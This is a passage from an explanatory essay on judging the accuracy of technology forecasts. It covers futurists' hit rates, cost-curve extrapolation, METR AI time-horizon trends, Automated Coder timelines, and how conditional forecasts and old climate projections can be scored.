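The 0.76 is an average across sources, at least two of which contradicted each other. One said electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, while the other predicted such a gun firing from an aircraft. The figure also leaves out technologies that appeared by 2020 but that nobody had predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this the study's most serious limitation, because an army that fails to foresee a weapon may first encounter it when an enemy uses it.

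### Three science fiction writers

Readers may suspect that most collections of predictions were picked for being impressively right or amusingly wrong. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this by asking the firm Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their fiction, but Arb scored only their non-fiction, gathering 475 files, or about a third of it. Contractors helped with the scoring. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

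The counts below come from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* and cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. He left ambiguous cases and near misses out of his hit rates, but the rates in the last column include them.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Right as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
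| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to study documents and photographs. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

Karnofsky concludes that this is a respectable record for off-the-cuff guesses. He thinks forecasts about advanced AI deserve more trust, because the people making them have spent much longer weighing evidence and stating their uncertainty. He argues that even if those forecasts were only as good as Asimov's, people should take seriously the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history. He also says people often confuse two complaints about futurists. He accepts that many were overconfident, but not that they were unable to make interesting predictions with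 a reasonable chance of being right.

The programmer Dan Luu disagrees with Arb's scoring. He found that Arb had marked two passages as "unambiguously right" when one said only that something "may well" happen and the other was made up mostly of questions. He also objects to using hit rates on vague predictions to defend precise predictions.

That last objection is a strong one for dated forecasts. Most of the writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb filled in the author's average. Only 25 of the 458 predictions in the table were about technology, hard to make at the time and definitely dated. Of those, 11 were right, 7 wrong and 7 ambiguous. Karnofsky's data support his claim that long-range predictions can be interesting and right, but 25 cases are too few to estimate how often dated ones are right.

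The grading has had one small check. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract and score the predictions in an article by Asimov. After Spicer adjusted the model's instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's, it gave 7 of 10 matching predictions the same score as Arb.

### One-year forecasts about AI

Forecasters who look only a year ahead can write more precise predictions and find out sooner whether they were right. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, which gives a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for those that were partly right.

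Of the 69 predictions, 33 (48%) came true exactly as worded. That hit rate doesn't make the predictions worthless. The authors say that most concerned events with a low base rate, and if each had had a 20% chance, getting 48% right would be impressive. The hit rate alone can't show how good the predictions were, because it doesn't account for what informed people expected at the time.

Many of the failed predictions had the right direction but expected change too soon. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. Their record was best on what companies would do (75%) and weakest on investment and geopolitics (38% each, with half credit), although the two weakest categories contain only four predictions each.

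In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra named two tasks in each of five areas, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. Her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), published a review of how these forecasts stood on 13 August.

| Area | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
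| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Very close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Ambiguous |

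Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her doubt about the journal paper was whether AI could explain its results well enough to write it unaided, not whether it could do the mathematics. In the couple of months before her review, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples, so she felt AI had reached this milestone "in spirit".

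A review in August is bound to find more tasks completed early than failed, because a task due in December can't count as failed until the deadline passes. Cotra also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too. Ten forecasts are too few to reveal much about anyone's calibration. If the visual novel counts as done and the four tasks marked "Not done" stay that way, her Brier score could still end up anywhere from 0.04 to 0.22, depending on the party, the video and the paper.

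### Why the hit rates can't be ranked

These hit rates range from 14% to 76%, but the same forecasts can get very different scores under different rules. The rates alone therefore don't show that Army forecasters did better than RAND's.

| Forecasts | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| 81 military forecasts (Kott and Perconti) | 89% pointed to a promising area of research | 73% were more than half true |
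| 69 AI forecasts (State of AI Report) | 57%, with half credit for partial hits | 48%, full hits only |
| 9 software forecasts from 2004 by the engineer Steve Yegge (Luu) | 78–89%, for getting the direction right | 50%, as written |
| 66 forecasts by Asimov (Karnofsky) | 44%, leaving out ambiguous cases | 35%, including them |

Changing the margin of error also has a large effect. Mullins calculated that her guesser would succeed 8% of the time with a margin of 10% of the forecast's length on either side, and 60% of the time with a margin of 100%.

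The choice of which claims to score can matter even more than the scoring rule. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both used a 30% window, but only 14% of long-range technology forecasts succeeded in the first study, compared with 37% (47 of 128) in the second. They differed mainly in which documents they read. In an extreme case, the economist Bryan Caplan has reported winning all 23 of his resolved public bets. Luu explains that Caplan mostly waits for someone to make an unrealistic claim and then bets against it. This is a good way to expose bad forecasts, but someone who only bets against big changes will rarely be the first to predict one.

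Hard predictions fail more often than easy ones, so a forecaster who sticks to easy ones can look better than one who doesn't. Heinlein got 32% of his predictions right overall, but only 1 of the 17 that Arb's graders considered difficult. The graders had to guess, decades later, which predictions had seemed difficult at the time.

Finally, graders differ in how strictly they read predictions. Luu read them strictly and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, with Ray Kurzweil in between. Nobody knows how Arb's graders would have scored the same predictions, or how Luu would have scored all of Asimov's. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, though it publishes a reason for every verdict so that readers can object.

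### Comparisons inside a single study

Comparing two groups of forecasts within one study avoids some of these problems, because the same people scored both groups by the same rule. The best-supported finding from such comparisons is that forecasts about information technology are more accurate than others. Albright found this in the 1967 list. Kott and Perconti found it in the military forecasts, where statements about sensors, communications and computing averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but could not tell from their data why.

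These forecasts all come from decades when computer chips were getting steadily better and cheaper. If Albright is right that this steady trend made the forecasts easy, computing would become harder to predict if the trend broke, and another technology with an equally steady trend should be as predictable as computing was.

The evidence that trends give better dates than experts is weaker. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that they do, but the two studies came from the same firm, used the same scoring rule and had one of the NASA documents in common, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

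Both studies also report that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but this finding covers only events that have happened, since the others have no date to compare. Mullins's main analysis therefore leaves out 187 of 423 forecasts. Some of those said that an existing situation would continue, but most of the rest named something that had not happened when the researchers checked. Counting them, long-range forecasts that missed their dates were probably more often too early than too late, so the finding is weak evidence against adding a few years to every prediction.

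## Extrapolating a trend and turning it into a date

Albright thought that computing in 1967 was easy to forecast because it was already improving steadily. To get a date from such a trend, a forecaster extends the curve and finds the year it reaches a given level. Researchers have tested this method on dozens of technologies and know roughly how large its errors tend to be. They know much less about which level corresponds to a milestone such as an AI that replaces programmers.

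### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. The doubling time later lengthened to 18 months and then two years, according to *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by about 1,000, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

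Researchers now also use "Moore's law" for the more general claim that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aeroplanes, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles.

Moore's law: cost = A × e^(−rt)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here t is time in years, x is cumulative production, and the forecaster estimates A, B, r and w from past data. Under Moore's law progress depends only on time, so nobody can change its pace, but under Wright's law a government can speed it up by subsidising production.

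The two laws are hard to tell apart because the production of most improving technologies also grows exponentially. If x grows as e^(gt), Moore's law turns into Wright's law with w = r/g, and both give the same forecast. For example, solar panels have been getting about 10% cheaper a year while production doubled roughly every three years, so their cost fell about 26% with each doubling. The forecasts would differ only if production's growth rate changed. If production began doubling every two years, Wright's law would imply a fall in cost of about 14% a year, while Moore's law would still imply 10%.

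### Testing the laws on the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a law only to data from before some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between laws.

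A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. Forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Predicting a date with Wright's law also requires a forecast of production.

Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, so their dataset leaves out inventions that never reached the market or soon left it. The results apply to products already being made in quantity.

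### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a trend forecast should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

For an improving technology, the drift is negative. The shocks have a standard deviation of K and are permanent, so if a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels one year, the expected path continues from the higher price instead of returning to the old trend line.

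The forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. Two things then go wrong. New shocks accumulate, and because each adds K² to the variance, τ years of them add K²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly off, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which adds K²τ²/m. Together:

error variance ≈ K²(τ + τ²/m)

Up to τ = m, the shocks matter more. Beyond that, most of the error comes from not knowing the slope.

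Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only six years of costs. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they allowed for this, the formula fitted well. There was some sign that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

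This is a strong result, but it leaves out 13 of the 66 technologies Farmer and Lafond began with. They removed these, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to remove.

### From an error in cost to an error in date

Suppose a forecaster has 20 yearly changes in the price of a solar panel and wants to forecast the price ten years ahead, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates for solar of a downward drift of 0.1 a year and K = 0.15.

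τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/20 = 15

standard deviation = 0.15 × √15 = 0.58

The central forecast is a price 37% of today's. An error of 0.58 in the logarithm is a factor of about 1.8, so the price should be between 21% and 66% of today's about two times in three. Someone planning a solar farm could tolerate that uncertainty, since panels get at least a third cheaper anywhere in the range.

Suppose we want to predict when the price will reach 37%. The curve falls by 0.1 a year, so an error of 0.58 in height shifts the date by 0.58 ÷ 0.1, or about six years. The price can be later than predicted by more years than it can be early, because shocks keep accumulating until it reaches 37%. The bottom of the range reaches 37% just before year 6, and the top reaches it only in year 19. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises the simple estimate of the error from six years to nearly eight.

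The table shows the same calculation for other technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and K, again with 20 past changes and a ten-year horizon.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | K | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | factor of 2.5 | 2 years |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | factor of 25 | 4 years |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | factor of 1.8 | 6 years |
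| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | factor of 1.4 | 15 years |

The forecast for aluminium has the smallest error in cost but the largest in date, because when a cost curve is nearly flat, a small error in cost greatly shifts the date at which it reaches a given price. Nobody could predict the cost of DNA sequencing a decade ahead to within a factor of ten, but its cost falls so steeply that the date it will reach any given price can be predicted fairly well.

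Nagy and colleagues' forecast for electricity from home solar panels has the same problem. Their central curve fell from 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to 2 cents in 2030, crossing the price of coal power, then about 5 cents, around the end of 2021. But the lower edge of their error band was already below the coal price in 2020, at 3 cents, and the upper edge was still above it in 2030, at 11 cents.

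### Extending AI time horizons to the end of 2026

The trend that AI forecasters use most comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time humans took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% or 80% chance of success. It measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model can work.

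In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best was 1.5 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). About 8.4 months of the year remained, so a trend that doubles every D months gives 1.5 × 2^(8.4/D) hours at the end of the year.

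| Doubling time | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | When the curve reaches 3 hours 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6.4 hours | late August |
| 5.5 months | 4.3 hours | mid-October |
| 7 months | 3.4 hours | end of November |

Each of these doubling times had some basis. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days (seven months) historically, but about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, reported cutting its estimate from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

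The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts on the panel, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The experts' figure matches a seven-month doubling time, so they were in effect forecasting a return to the long-run pace after two faster years, though some may have reached it by different reasoning.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a reading of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The seven-month curve reaches that level at the end of November. The readings don't show that horizons doubled in 18 days, because new models arrive at irregular intervals and the 1.5-hour reading belonged to a model that was already out when the survey opened. A fairer calculation would start from that model's release. Starting two months earlier raises the four-month forecast from 6.4 to 9 hours and the seven-month forecast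 from 3.4 to 4.2 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give a success rate. If the week is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about 7 hours, roughly twice the panel's medians, assuming the two differ by a factor of 5.5, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. If the week is an 80% horizon, the panel's medians were too low by a factor of more than ten. The new update also uses longer and more open-ended tasks, so part of the change could come from the different tasks.

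In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra expected a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the old trend. Less than two months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative.

### How much a horizon reading says about a date

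Multiplying the number of doublings in a reading's error range by the doubling time converts the error into months. The 95% interval for that 12-hour reading ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is more than a year of progress. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to separate the best models. By May, METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

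The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested.

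It is also unclear whether each doubling of the time horizon takes the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks take people with how hard they are for 26 AI models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the lower range, a modest gain in ability lengthens a model's horizon a lot, which can make progress look faster than it was.

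Outside METR's tasks, the gap may be much larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at four months per doubling. These are quite different kinds of measurement, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. METR's tasks are tidy and automatically scored, and the people who set the human times were new to each task.

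### A curve that reaches infinity

Some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. In one version of the AI Futures Project's 2025 timelines model, which accompanied *AI 2027*, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the next takes 0.9D, then 0.81D, and so on. These times add up to 10D, so the horizon becomes infinite after 10D months.

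The blogger titotal criticized this curve in June 2025, arguing that the past data gave little support for its shape and that the forecast hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start.

An invented example shows how little the starting point matters on an accelerating curve. The target is a horizon of one working month (167 hours), and the first doubling takes five months. The curve reaches the target in 31 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and in 40 months from 15 seconds. Making the first AI 60 times worse therefore delays the target by only nine months, compared with 30 months on an ordinary exponential. A forecast like this depends much more on the assumed acceleration than on the measurements.

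In reply, the authors accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but they defended the idea of acceleration. They argued that an AI able to do anything a skilled person can do, however long it takes, has no finite horizon, so if such an AI is ever to exist, the curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential. That is a reasonable argument that the curve will bend, but it doesn't justify the 10% figure or the assumption that the bend begins now.

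Later readings suggest that the curve rose too fast. In August 2025 GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A reader replying in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform* noted that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year. The best reading was 1.5 hours in April 2026 and 3 hours 6 minutes in May. Horizons have nevertheless been doubling faster than they did before 2024, so *AI 2027* was right about the direction of the change.

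Eli Lifland, a co-author, distrusted the model's output at the time. The model gave December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than Automated Coder, but he put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

### Three numbers behind the Automated Coder date

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had stopped relying mainly on time horizons, because people disagree strongly about how much the time-horizon trend will accelerate and nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

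A forecast date also depends on a judgment about what horizon is required. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, though it did not involve any measurement of horizons.

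The replacement starts from the coding speedup, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. A speedup of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the model tracks the speedup minus 1 and assumes that this excess grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present speedup of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x for the Automated Coder. The time left is then:

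months = doubling time × log₂[(threshold − 1) ÷ (present speedup − 1)]

months = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 5 × 4.25 = 21

Counting from 16 August 2026, when the post came out, this gives May 2028. (The group also has a fuller model with similar results. All its dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.)

The table changes one input at a time, using only values that the authors cite as evidence.

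| Input changed | New value | Where it comes from | Months left | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present speedup | 1.04x | Low end of a METR study | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present speedup | 1.2x | High end of the same study | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present speedup | 4x | Survey of Anthropic staff | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 2 months | Raw growth in Anthropic surveys | 8 | May 2027 |
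| Doubling time | 3.5 months | The same growth, adjusted for an unusually strong model | 15 | November 2027 |
| Threshold | 32x | The group's fuller model | 25 | September 2028 |

The present speedup has the largest effect, moving the date by two and a half years, which is surprising for a quantity that people could in principle measure today. The effect is large because the model uses the speedup's excess over 1. Going from 1.04x to 1.2x multiplies that excess by five and brings the date forward by almost a year, though the difference would hardly matter to a programmer.

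How much this range should worry a reader depends on the METR study. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, and METR thought its results were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Without that study, the lowest estimate is Ryan Greenblatt's 1.7x for AI research work as a whole. The range from 1.7x to 4x changes the wait by about ten months, slightly less than the range of doubling times does. Each extra month of doubling time adds about four months to the wait.

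The surveys are unreliable evidence for both numbers. Anthropic staff reported a speedup of 1.25x with one model in September 2025 and 4x with another about seven months later. The excess over 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings. But the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. If the true figure in September had been 1.5x, the raw doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of 2. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant exaggeration would distort the estimated level more than the estimated growth rate.

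A randomised experiment could do better. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. The pilot compared two AIs on a single task, so it can't supply the model's first input, which compares AI with no AI. A similar experiment could supply that input if it included a group working without AI.

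### Does a 20x speedup mean an Automated Coder?

The choice of threshold moves the date by less than four months in the table, but only because there is so little evidence for it that the authors offer just two values. They based both on their own reasoning, since no company has reached the milestone.

Suppose AI does 95% of a programmer's work almost instantly and can't do the remaining 5% at all. The programmer finishes the whole job 20 times faster, so under the model the milestone has been reached. But a company that dismissed its programmers couldn't finish any jobs, because no one would do the remaining 5%. One reader of the August post made this objection, arguing that evidence of AI working without people should count for more than evidence of AI helping them.

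The fuller model avoids the problem by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do will rise until it covers all of them. The justification given is that it's unrealistic to expect people to always remain better at some tasks. That may well be right, but a 20x speedup could come long before AI can do the last few.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on speedups, time horizons and company revenue, gave nearly the same date, and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. It is a weak reason, because the same few people chose the threshold in each method, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the results of the simple speedup model before setting his own inputs for it.

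METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their fuller model, from August, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

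Either the model was too confident or METR's estimate is too high. The estimate is sensitive to assumptions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR's figure for the faster growth in test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how METR judged the difficulty of the tests.

### When to extend a trend and when to distrust the date

A trend is safest to extend when the record is longer than the forecast, because uncertainty about the slope then stays smaller than the effect of future shocks. It also helps if the unit of measurement has kept the same meaning throughout. A kilowatt-hour is still the same amount of energy, but METR has had to add harder tasks as models became able to do the old ones. Readers can check the slope by fitting it to different periods. If the doubling time is 210 days in one period and 135 in another, a forecast should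 cover both, and its author should explain any preference for the faster one.

The cause of the trend should also be likely to last and to apply to the case being predicted. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. This supports extending the trend for such work, but gives much less reason to extend it to management or law.

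A date for "solar power at 6 cents" can be wrong only if the curve is wrong, because the milestone is a value of the measured quantity. For a milestone like "an AI that replaces programmers", someone also has to decide which value stands for it. That decision is a guess if the forecaster cannot point to past cases in which reaching the value brought the milestone about, or if the value changes whenever a new model impresses people.

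Another warning sign is that models score highly on the measure but fail at work that resembles the milestone. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six AI models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful, although time horizons on checkable tasks were still growing exponentially.

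## Conditional forecasts and how to score them

The AI Futures Project forecasts dates for an Automated Coder on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. These are conditional forecasts, so a reader who wants a date to plan around must also judge how likely the condition is to hold.

### Combining two branches

The conditional probability P(B given A) is the chance of B among the cases in which A happens, or P(A and B) ÷ P(A). Getting from there to a plain forecast of B takes a conditional probability for each branch and the chance of A:

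P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

Suppose an analyst gives solar subsidies a 70% chance of continuing. She gives solar power an 80% chance of undercutting coal by 2030 if the subsidies continue and a 40% chance if they end.

P(B) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

A colleague who accepts both conditional forecasts but gives the subsidies only a 30% chance gets 52%. The two people's forecasts for solar power differ only because they disagree about how likely legislators are to approve the subsidies.

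The simplest way to score a conditional forecast is to wait and see whether the condition occurs. If the subsidies continue, the analyst's 80% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 when solar wins and 0.64 when it doesn't. If the subsidies end, the 80% forecast is void and her 40% forecast is scored instead.

Scoring a conditional forecast only when its condition occurs is fair, but it leaves most forecasts with unlikely conditions unscored and gives people little reason to take care over them. In an ordinary forecast, someone who states a probability of p while believing q adds (p − q)² to their expected Brier score. In a conditional forecast, the expected penalty is only P(A) × (p − q)², where P(A) is the probability of the condition. Exaggerating by 30 percentage points adds 0.09 when the condition is certain, but 0.0009 when it has a 1% chance. Someone who makes alarming claims about the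 effects of a law that is unlikely to pass therefore faces a very small expected penalty.

The other way to score a conditional forecast is to put the inputs that actually occurred into the forecaster's model and compare the output with what happened. This works even when the stated condition was not exactly met, but only if the forecaster published the inputs as well as the answer.

### What past climate projections got right

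Climate scientists did publish their inputs. A projection of global warming combines a climate model with a forecast of "forcing", the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. The economist Ross McKitrick, a critic of attempts to vindicate old climate models, splits projections the same way. McKitrick (2020) notes that emissions forecasts rest on social and economic projections from outside the climate model.

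*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. As published, 10 matched, meaning the 95% range for the gap between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

The researchers then allowed for errors in the forcing by comparing the warming per unit of forcing in each projection with the same ratio in the real world. This tests much the same thing as rerunning the old models with the correct forcing would, as long as warming rises in proportion to forcing. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched. Five that had missed now matched, and one that had matched now missed.

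The best-known miss comes from a 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA, which featured in testimony to Congress. They called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible" of their three scenarios, but it overstated the later warming by about 54%. Scenario B clearly fails as a dated forecast. At the observed rate, the warming it projected for 2017 would arrive around 2033, about 16 years late and far outside the 30% margin that Mullins allowed in her study of old forecasts.

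But forcing in Scenario B grew 27% faster than it did in reality. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing. With an error of that size, the warming forecast for 2017 would arrive about six years late, which is within Mullins's margin. So the climate model somewhat overestimated warming, and the forecast of gases such as methane made its error look much larger.

Grading all three of Hansen's scenarios as dated forecasts would make even less sense. They assumed different emissions, so at least two had to be wrong about what would happen, however good the physics. The paper said Scenario A would eventually be "on the high side of reality" and described Scenario C as a more drastic cut in emissions than most people had imagined.

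The table shows how the adjustment changed some of the skill scores, for which the baseline is no change in temperature.

| Projection | Skill as published | Skill per unit of forcing | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 | Too much warming per unit of forcing, hidden by too little forcing |
| Hansen, Scenario A, 1988 | 0.38 | 0.81 | Forcing grew 97% too fast |
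| Hansen, Scenario B, 1988 | 0.48 | 0.79 | Forcing grew 27% too fast |
| Hansen, Scenario C, 1988 | 0.66 | 0.28 | Forcing stayed roughly flat after 2000 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 | Forcing grew 55% too fast |

Mitchell's projection shows that a dated forecast can come true even when the model behind it is wrong. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once, ignoring the time the oceans take to warm, so they produced too much warming for a given forcing. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so the forcing was too small. The two errors roughly cancelled, and the temperatures came out right.

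For the same reason, the adjustment didn't raise average skill, which was 0.69 on both measures. Greater uncertainty also explains part of the rise from 10 matches to 14. Scientists know past forcing less precisely than past temperature, and for 13 of the 17 projections the error range around the skill score is wider after the adjustment, which makes a match easier.

The ratio becomes misleading when the assumed forcing differs too much from reality, as in Scenario C. That scenario came from the same model as A and B, so its physics can't be much worse, yet its adjusted score is about a third of theirs.

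Even so, this is good evidence that the models had captured how forcing warms the planet. In the early 1970s scientists thought the world had been cooling for some decades, so extending that trend would have given the wrong direction. "No change" was therefore a harder baseline to beat than it would be for a quantity that everyone knew was rising.

Which score matters depends on the decision. A city choosing the height of a sea wall needs to know how warm it will get, so an error about emissions matters as much as an error about physics. A government deciding whether to cut emissions needs the conditional forecast, because it is choosing the level of emissions.

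A forecaster can blame a failed forecast on its inputs. Hausfather and colleagues avoided this problem by including only papers that had published their projected carbon dioxide levels alongside their projected temperatures. A forecaster who wants to be judged the same way has to write down the inputs in advance.

### Finding the early event that matters most

Most people who care about a distant outcome can't wait for it, so they want to know which earlier event would be most informative about it. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such events for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

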